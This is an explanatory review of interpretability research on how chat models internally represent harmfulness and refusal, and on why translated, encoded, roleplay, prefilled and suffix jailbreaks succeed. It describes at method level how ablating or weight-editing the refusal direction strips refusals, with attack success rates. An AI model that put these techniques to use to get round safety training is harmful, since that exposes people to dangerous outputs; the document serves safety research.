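# Whether translated, encoded and reframed harmful requests differ inside a language model

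## Changes to a harmful request and how they are compared inside a model

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. But a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English will sometimes answer it when it is translated into another language, written in code, or placed inside a story. A reworked request that succeeds in this way is called a jailbreak. The simplest way to study jailbreaks is to count refusals. Newer work compares the numbers the model computes internally for the plain request with those it computes for the changed one.

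A user might want an email that would trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. In the plain form, the user asks for it in English. In the translated form, the user asks in another language, such as Yoruba. In the encoded form, the user writes the English request in a cipher that the model has to undo. In the reframed form, the user leaves the request readable and adds context around it, such as a character for the model to play. All four are requests for the same email, but a model's replies can differ greatly. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 572 harmful prompts. It complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

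A shift axis is a way of changing a request while keeping its meaning, such as translation, encoding or reframing. Existing catalogues of jailbreaks use finer categories. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism. The benchmark treats the model as a black box, so its categories do not show whether two attacks from different families change the model's internal computation in the same way.

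Changing a request's form can also change its meaning. Translation can lose a nuance, and a roleplay adds instructions that the plain request never had. Researchers therefore need a control. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired every harmful request with one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal, then put both into the same roleplay. Any effect the roleplay has on all text applies to both requests, so the remaining difference between them has much more to do with harm.

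Most of the direct evidence on these questions comes from open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download. How far it applies to the largest commercial systems has to be inferred.

### Three questions behind one refusal rate

Suppose that translating, encoding and reframing a set of harmful requests each lower the refusal rate from 95% to 40%. The same drop could have a different cause in each case, so researchers need to check separately whether the model can interpret the request, whether it represents the request as harmful, and whether its internal state shifts towards refusal.

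The first question is whether the model can read the request, because a model that cannot decode a cipher may produce nonsense, and a simple count of refusal phrases would record that as a failure to refuse. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) separates these cases by sorting replies into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. Under its rules, a reply that opens with a warning and then gives usable instructions still counts as harmful compliance.

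Harm recognition here means an internal state that distinguishes a harmful request from a similar harmless one, whatever the model replies. Models' behaviour hints that recognition and refusal don't always occur together. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants and found that they refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. Given a request about secretly recording someone, Gemini correctly identified the harmful intent and the privacy consequences, but still suggested hiding places for the camera. Baichuan refused the same request but judged it harmless. These findings are based on what the assistants wrote, and a model's written account of a request may not match the internal state that drives its answer.

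An encoding could leave the model's representation of harm intact and disrupt only the later step that turns it into a refusal, or it could degrade the representation itself. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these two cases. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that the first calls for repairing how the model uses the information, while the second calls for more or better safety data.

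### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, each layer performs two additions:

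$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each token's vector separately. Every layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, which researchers can also add to or subtract from.

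The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token's activation can depend only on the text up to and including that token. The activation on the first word of a request therefore contains no information about how the request ends, so researchers who want a summary of the whole request have to use activations near its end.

The end of a request can mean either of two positions, because the chat template adds special tokens before and after the user's words. The last instruction token is the final token of the request itself. The template then adds tokens that close the user's turn and introduce the model's reply, and the final one is the last template token. The model has read the whole request by either position, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the activation at the last instruction token mainly encodes harmfulness and the activation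 at the last template token mainly encodes refusal.

The token position used also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the final token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies that both report a "refusal score" may have measured it at different layers and positions.

### Directions, probes and interventions

An activation in a model of this size has thousands of entries, and researchers do not expect any one entry to stand for harm. They look for a direction instead, a particular combination of entries along which harmful and harmless requests differ. The usual recipe is the difference in means, the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another:

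$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at a fixed layer and position. The choice of $A$ and $B$ determines what the direction $r$ can represent. If $A$ contains harmful prompts and $B$ harmless ones, $r$ will reflect harmfulness and any other difference between the sets, such as topic, length or how likely the model is to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* splits prompts by whether the model refused them, which ties the direction more closely to the model's behaviour.

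With a direction in hand, one can ask how much of it an activation contains. The projection is a single number, computed with the unit-length version of the direction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad p(x) = \hat{r}^{\top} x$$

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers use it to compare an activation with a direction, or one direction with another. Measured values tend to be moderate. For example, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it accepted.

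For a changed request, the useful quantity is often relative. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the harmful-minus-benign difference twice, once for plain requests ($r$) and once for the same requests inside a roleplay ($\delta$), and report

$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that stabilises the division. A value near 1 means that the contrast between harmful and benign is as strong along the original direction as it was without the roleplay. A value near 0 means that little of it remains there.

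A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The simplest kind projects each activation onto a difference in means and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. If a probe can separate new harmful requests from new harmless ones, the activations at the layer and position it reads contain information that distinguishes the two. The model may not use that information when it writes a reply, and a probe trained on plain English may misclassify requests written in a cipher for reasons unrelated to harm.

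To learn whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. Steering adds the direction to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Ablation removes whatever component of the activation lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

Multiplying the second formula by $\hat{r}^{\top}$ shows that the projection of $x'$ onto $r$ is zero. The components perpendicular to $r$ are unchanged. If steering makes the model refuse more harmless requests, then adding the direction is enough to cause refusals. If ablation makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, then the model depended on the direction to refuse them. Neither result shows which concept the direction represents.

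*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows why the difference between reading a model's internal states and intervening on them matters. Its researchers fitted a probe to encoded prompts but could support it only with correlations, so they withdrew their attempt to describe the model's internals and reported its behaviour instead.

### The refusal direction experiment of 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) set the standard for intervention in this field. Arditi and colleagues examined whether one direction could account for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3).

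For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from published safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed a difference in means at every layer and at every template token after the request. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

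The main test first used 100 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark, JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. The researchers then ablated the direction at all layers and token positions so that no later layer could restore it, and the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers also added the direction at a single layer on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began refusing those too. They scored refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because that method misses incoherent or evasive replies, they also used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge whether each reply was harmful.

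Permanently editing the model's weights so that no component writes to the direction is mathematically equivalent to ablation. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The percentages below are the share of replies that HarmBench's classifier counted as successful attacks. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

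| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama 2 results complicate the idea that a single mechanism controls refusal. Llama 2's default system prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful content, and with that prompt the edited models still refused most of the time. The researchers speculate that the edit disables the trained refusal mechanism but not the ability to follow instructions, including an instruction to avoid harmful content.

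General ability was mostly preserved. For the largest model in each family, scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by at most 1.5 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. But all five models scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that the direction controls refusal in these models, but it provides much less evidence about harm. The models refuse most of the harmful training prompts, so the difference in means mixes harm with refusal. The examples do not separate the two either. When the team added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added vector may have changed the model's judgement of yoga,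 or it may have caused a refusal, after which the model produced the kind of reason that refusals usually contain. The researchers allow that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also challenges the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

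The 2024 paper examined how one kind of jailbreak affects a model's internals. This was the adversarial suffix, a string that an algorithm optimises and appends to the request. Suffixes suppressed the spread of the refusal direction across token positions. It remains open whether translation, encoding and reframing do the same, and how the model's recognition of harm changes when they do.

### A toy example in two dimensions

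A hypothetical model has activations with only two entries. The first measures harm and the second measures the tendency to refuse, and the model refuses whenever the second is above 2. A plain harmless request is at (0, 0). The table gives the positions of the four forms of the phishing request. The coordinates are invented and don't show where real translated, encoded or reframed requests fall.

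| Form of the request | Harm | Refusal | Reply | Projection on the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 4 | refuses | 5.7 |
| Translated | 2 | 3 | refuses | 3.5 |
| Encoded | 1 | 1 | answers | 1.4 |
| Reframed | 4 | 1 | answers | 3.5 |

The encoded and reframed requests have the same value on the refusal axis, and the model answers both. On the harm axis, the reframed request scores as high as the plain one, while the encoded request scores almost as low as a harmless one. An experimenter who only counted refusals or measured the refusal axis would call the two jailbreaks equivalent.

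An experimenter who does not know the axes has to estimate a direction from plain prompts, and the last column shows the resulting scores. Subtracting the plain harmless request from the plain harmful one gives (4, 4), which points halfway between harm and refusal and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Along this direction, the translated and reframed requests get the same score, (2 + 3)/√2 = (4 + 1)/√2, even though the model refuses one and answers the other.

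Removing the refusal axis and removing the mixed direction both make the model answer the plain request. The first moves the request from (4, 4) to (4, 0), which leaves the harm entry unchanged, and the second moves it to (0, 0). Ablation therefore can't distinguish the two directions if the only behaviour measured is whether the model answers. Telling them apart requires a second behaviour that depends on the harm entry and not on the refusal entry.

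In real models, the two quantities may be strongest at different token positions, and their directions need not be perpendicular. Still, Zhao and colleagues found something close to this picture in Llama 2, where the two directions they extracted had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. They measured each request's harmfulness score at the last instruction token and its refusal score at the last template token. Many harmful requests that the model accepted still had a positive harmfulness score, much like the reframed request in the table.

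In the toy model, adding 2 to every refusal value would raise the encoded and reframed requests to 3, and the model would refuse both. It would also refuse a harmless request that had started at 0.5. Setting each request's refusal value equal to its harm value would be more selective. The reframed request would rise to 4, so the model would refuse it while still answering harmless requests. The encoded request would stay at 1, and the model would keep answering it until further training raised its harm value.

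## Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tried this in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They found requests whose harmfulness did not match whether the model refused them, and computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They then asked the models a question chosen so that the two directions should push the answer opposite ways.

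The harmful requests came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench, three collections of plainly worded harmful prompts. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused the XSTest question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy.

### Refusal without the template's closing tokens

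Zhao and colleagues began by removing the special tokens that the chat template normally adds after the user's request, so that the model had to reply straight after the request's last word. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal with closing tokens (%) | Refusal without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
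| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

The closing tokens are the same for every request, so they add no information about any particular one, but removing them lowered the refusal rate by 15 to 37 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may not fully form a refusal signal until they process these tokens.

That reading is limited because all three models still refused most of the requests, so much of what produces refusal must be in place before the closing tokens. A prompt without closing tokens is also an unusual input for a chat model, and that alone could weaken refusal. The observation gives a reason to compare the two token positions, but it doesn't show what either one encodes.

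### Requests that the models handle wrongly

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. On those requests, an activation that tracks harm looks the same as one that tracks refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

They first computed two reference points at each layer: the mean activation for refused harmful requests and the mean for accepted harmless ones. They then scored each exception by which mean it was closer to:

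$$s^{(l)}(x) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

A positive score groups a request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score groups it with the accepted harmless ones. Accepted harmful requests should therefore score positive at a token position that encodes harm and negative at one that encodes refusal. Refused harmless requests should show the reverse. The table gives the average results.

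| Position | Accepted harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | What the pattern fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless | harmfulness |
| Last template token | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful | refusal |

The pattern appeared in all three models. At the last template token, it emerged in early layers for Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers for Llama 2. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, from two before the end of the request to the end of the template. Only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

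The choice of datasets could also explain why the refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones at the last instruction token. All the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and other XSTest questions helped form the accepted harmless mean. An activation that reflected only the style of XSTest questions would therefore put the refused ones on the harmless side, whether or not it represented harm. Style doesn't explain the result at the last template token, where the refused XSTest questions were closer to the harmful requests. The clustering is thus better evidence that the last template token encodes refusal than that the last instruction token encodes harm.

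### Scores for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues next turned this comparison into a harmfulness score and a refusal score for every request, each averaged over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{inst}}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{temp}}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refuse}}\big) - \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{temp}}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accept}}\big)\Big]$$

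The subscripts "inst" and "temp" mark the last instruction token and the last template token. Each activation is compared with means from the same position. For example, a hypothetical request whose activations have an average cosine of 0.62 with the harmful means and 0.55 with the harmless means would get a harmfulness score of 0.07.

On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had negative harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests that it accepted still had positive ones. The team later applied the scores to jailbreaks and built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness score, but the evidence for separate representations comes from plain requests.

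These scores, which Zhao and colleagues call the model's "beliefs", measure only how similar an activation is to the average of one set of prompts compared with another. A request could score as harmful because it shares a topic or style with the harmful set.

The cut-off between harmful and harmless is also a convention. The researchers set it at zero, where an activation is equally similar to both means, but they acknowledge that another value may work better because the clusters probably overlap. Activations for different prompts often share a large component, so both cosine similarities are high and differ little. A modest shift in the cut-off could then reclassify many borderline requests.

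A fine-tuning experiment gives further evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its harmfulness scores stay nearly the same. The team trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

The same experiment indicates that the last template token encodes more than whether the model will refuse. After fine-tuning, the researchers computed a new direction at that token, from harmless requests the model accepted to harmful requests it now also accepted. Adding this direction to other harmless requests still made the model refuse them. Since the model accepted both of the original sets, the difference between them must reflect either information about harm or a leftover tendency to refuse.

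### Why both directions can cause refusal

To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position:

$$v^{(l)}_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful, inst}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless, inst}}, \qquad v^{(l)}_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refuse, temp}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accept, temp}}$$

The researchers added each direction to the activations for harmless requests, one layer at a time. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94% of requests), and the refusal direction caused the most at layer 11 (100%). On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

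One would expect this if the model recognises harm first and refuses as a result. As in the toy model, counting refusals can't show whether steering changed the harm value or only the refusal value. The weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2 is also consistent with this explanation, and the researchers speculate that a harmfulness signal alone is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. They are therefore different vectors, but the low similarity doesn't show that one of them represents harm, because vectors that point in different directions can still have the same effect on the model.

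### The reply inversion task

The prompt in the reply inversion task states what a user wants to do and, instead of asking for help, asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmful request therefore sounds like agreement, while the right answer for a harmless one is a word that models also use to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal normally push a model toward the same reply, but in this task harmfulness pushes it toward "Certainly" and refusal pushes it toward "No".

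The unsteered model answers "No" to a harmless request. Adding a direction should change that answer to "Certainly" if the direction makes the request seem harmful, but leave it at "No" if the direction only makes refusal words more likely. The table covers this and the other cases for Qwen2. Subtracting a direction means steering the opposite way.

| Request | Answer before steering | Steering | Expected if the direction stands for its name | Result |
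|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | add harmfulness | Certainly | shifted towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add refusal | No | mostly stayed at "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract refusal | Certainly | tended towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract harmfulness | No | shifted towards "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract refusal | Certainly | did not shift to "No" |

All five results fit the idea that one direction changes the model's judgement of harm and the other changes its choice of words. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns on Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. They had to adapt the wording to each model because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

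In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it would have made the request seem even safer, and the answer would have stayed "No". Steering seems instead to have removed a preference for negative words.

The second and fifth rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because in both, the word that steering favours is also the correct answer. The model would have given the same answer if steering had somewhat changed its judgement of harm but had a stronger effect on its choice of words. So the task shows that the refusal direction's main effect is not on the judgement of harm, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on that judgement.

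It is also unclear what counts as "refusal" in this task. On the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out to Zhao and colleagues that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction might work in a shallow way, by making the model produce refusal words. They said that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", steering could make the model sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No".

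Another complication is that the main comparison changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the template's closing tokens, because it had almost no effect when they added it only to the request.

The restricted version, with both directions applied before the question, is the fairer comparison. The harmfulness direction changed the answer and the refusal direction hardly did, which still supports two separate representations. However, the refusal direction may have had little effect because it was computed at the end of the template and then applied to the words of a request. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by computing harmful-minus-harmless directions at several token positions and adding each one before the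 question. The direction from the last instruction token had the largest effect on both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

### Differences between kinds of harm

A single harmfulness direction averages over very different requests. Zhao and colleagues used the CatQA dataset to split harmful requests into risk categories, then computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

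They then used the reply inversion task to test whether these differences mattered. For harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, they subtracted harmfulness directions taken from various categories and measured how often the model answered "No", meaning that the request would not cause harm.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 |
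| Adult content | 100 |
| Political campaigning | 32 |
| Average of all categories | 52 |

The average direction worked only about half the time, so a weak result from a general harmfulness direction doesn't prove that a model fails to detect a particular category of harm, because the direction may match that category poorly. The categories were more clearly separated in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2.

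It is less clear that the categories differ in harm rather than just in topic. Political campaigning and violence are different topics, and the last instruction token also carries information about topic. Comparing each harmful category with harmless requests on the same topic would help separate harm from topic.

The refusal directions may also be similar only for refusals of harmful content. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found separate, selectively removable components in Gemma 2 9B for refusing harmful content and for refusing questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains.

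### Whether token position explains the separation

The contrasts used to find the "harmfulness direction" and the "refusal direction" overlap heavily, although the names suggest that one compares harmful with harmless requests and the other compares refused with accepted requests. For both the harmful mean and the refusal mean, Zhao and colleagues mainly used AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the models refused. Harm and refusal therefore occur together in the data behind both directions, and the main difference between the directions is the token position.

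That matters because activations at the two positions have different structures. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal component. The ratio is low when a few components hold most of the variance. At the template token just before the model's answer, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson gives a figure.

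A narrow channel near the end of the prompt can carry little of a request's content. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture itself favours a near-perpendicular relation between content and decision, so finding one is unsurprising. The narrow channel could also help explain why Zhao and colleagues' refusal directions looked so similar across risk categories, since directions confined to a few dimensions tend to be more alike.

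Token identity is another possible confound. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted single harmful words into prompts for several models, including Qwen3.5, and measured how the activations changed. At the inserted word's token, 70% to 88% of the change was specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. A shared component associated with refusal appeared only at the last two tokens before the reply. This supports the view that refusal forms just before the reply, but it also shows how strongly an activation can reflect its own token.

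The same problem can affect the last instruction token. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to be commands and harmless ones questions, a direction could separate them by their final punctuation.

Such a confound would weaken the clustering results more than the reply inversion results. A direction that represented only punctuation might separate two datasets, but adding it should not make a model say that a harmless request could cause harm. Repeating the clustering test with the same final token on every request would show how much of the pattern remains.

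A fairer geometric comparison computes both directions at the same position. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. It derived the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals of harmful requests with harmful replies to such requests.

At layer 27, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 in Qwen2.5 7B. A difference in token position cannot explain the separation that remains in Llama, but much of the apparent separation in Qwen disappears, at least in the reply. These activations also reflect the text of the reply, which differs between a refusal and a compliant answer.

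### Later replications and challenges

Chua and colleagues also repeated the original comparison, taking the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply at layer 28. Whether a study finds two directions or something closer to one can therefore depend on the layer it examines.

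The researchers extended the analysis to Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. Separation on the prompt side was cleanest in the Llama and Gemma families, while Mistral and Qwen had more entangled directions. The low Qwen values in the layer-by-layer analysis are hard to reconcile with the description of Qwen as more entangled, so it is hard to count Qwen as a clear replication or a clear failure.

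*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the representations of harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct" in conversations where the attacker works towards a harmful goal over several messages. In most settings, directions from the instruction tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions from the later tokens did. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was weak.

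Changing one behaviour without the other is stronger evidence than a low cosine similarity between their directions. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B, and the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero. The model's score for judging whether actions were right or wrong hardly changed, falling from 0.75 to 0.73. This test avoids the double meaning of "No" in the reply inversion task. However, moral judgement is broader than recognising a harmful request, and the model refused few of the requests even before the ablation.

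Refusal can still depend on harmfulness even if a model represents the two separately. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying a single harm direction changed OLMo-3's refusals about as much as copying a larger set of moral directions did, but its moral judgements kept changing as the copied set grew. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on much of what the model represents about right and wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on broader moral content, and the sample was too small to settle the matter for Qwen2.5 7B.

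*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar link between harm and refusal in much smaller models. It studied an attack that supplies the opening of the model's reply, after which the model usually continues with the harmful answer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding the harm direction during the reply brought refusal back to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. On a fresh set of requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. Harm recognition can thus push the model back towards refusal, but only part of the time.

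Kwon also looked for a direction that would separate harmful requests the model refused from harmful requests it answered, which removes the difference in harm from the comparison. In his Qwen models, no single direction separated the two groups well and none worked for steering, although a probe that could combine many directions did considerably better. SmolLM2 1.7B did have a single usable direction. For the Qwen models, this suggests that the usual refusal direction works partly because of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

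Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof based on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and note that larger models may encode harm and refusal differently. Their three models are also old by 2026 standards. Chua and colleagues report that the directions carry over to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which extends the evidence to larger models but not to the newest ones.

Even two models of the same size and design can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained separately on the same data, gave them identical safety training, and compared which jailbreak prompts each one answered. The correlation between runs was 0.811, compared with 0.984 for copies of a single run. They measured behaviour, so the figures don't show that the internal directions vary as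 much, but they are a reason to repeat the steering experiments on several training runs before assuming the result holds for a whole model family.

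## What makes two internal directions distinct

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues relied on both a low cosine similarity and the reply inversion task. One kind of evidence can hold without the other, because "distinct" can mean at least four things:

- Geometric: the two directions have a low cosine similarity.
- Causal: removing one direction leaves the strength and effect of the other unchanged.
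- Behavioural: steering along each direction makes the model reply differently.
- Weight-based: the behaviours tied to the two directions rely on different weights, so deleting the weights behind one leaves the other intact.

### How low a cosine similarity has to be

Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5 14B, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.014 of zero, so two directions with a similarity of 0.4 have a good deal in common. Two estimates of the same direction from different prompts will have a similarity a little below 1.

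*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured how much estimates of the same refusal direction vary between samples of prompts in Gemma 2 9B. For each kind of refusal, it estimated the direction repeatedly, each time from a new sample of 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. Estimates for the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the kind. Directions for different kinds were usually much less similar.

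| Pair of refusal directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Mistaken refusals of harmless requests and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Sampling noise can't explain gaps this large. Topic alone probably can't either, since each kind of refusal covered many subjects. But these numbers don't measure whether the directions have different effects.

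### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet much the same criteria that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose among their candidate directions.

In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less.

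The team then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone contains every mixture of them with non-negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. It includes only combinations of the arrows with non-negative coefficients, because negative ones could cancel the effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the edges of each cone together with random mixtures of them, then ablated 256 directions sampled from the cone.

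Cones of up to five dimensions appeared in all the models tested. The weakest samples from cones with more dimensions were less effective, especially in smaller models.

Any two edges of a cone have a cosine similarity of zero, yet ablating either can make the model answer harmful requests.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Ablating a direction leaves the components of an activation perpendicular to it unchanged, but only at the layer where the ablation takes place. The next layer computes new values from the whole activation, and the amount it adds along one direction may depend on the activation's component along another.

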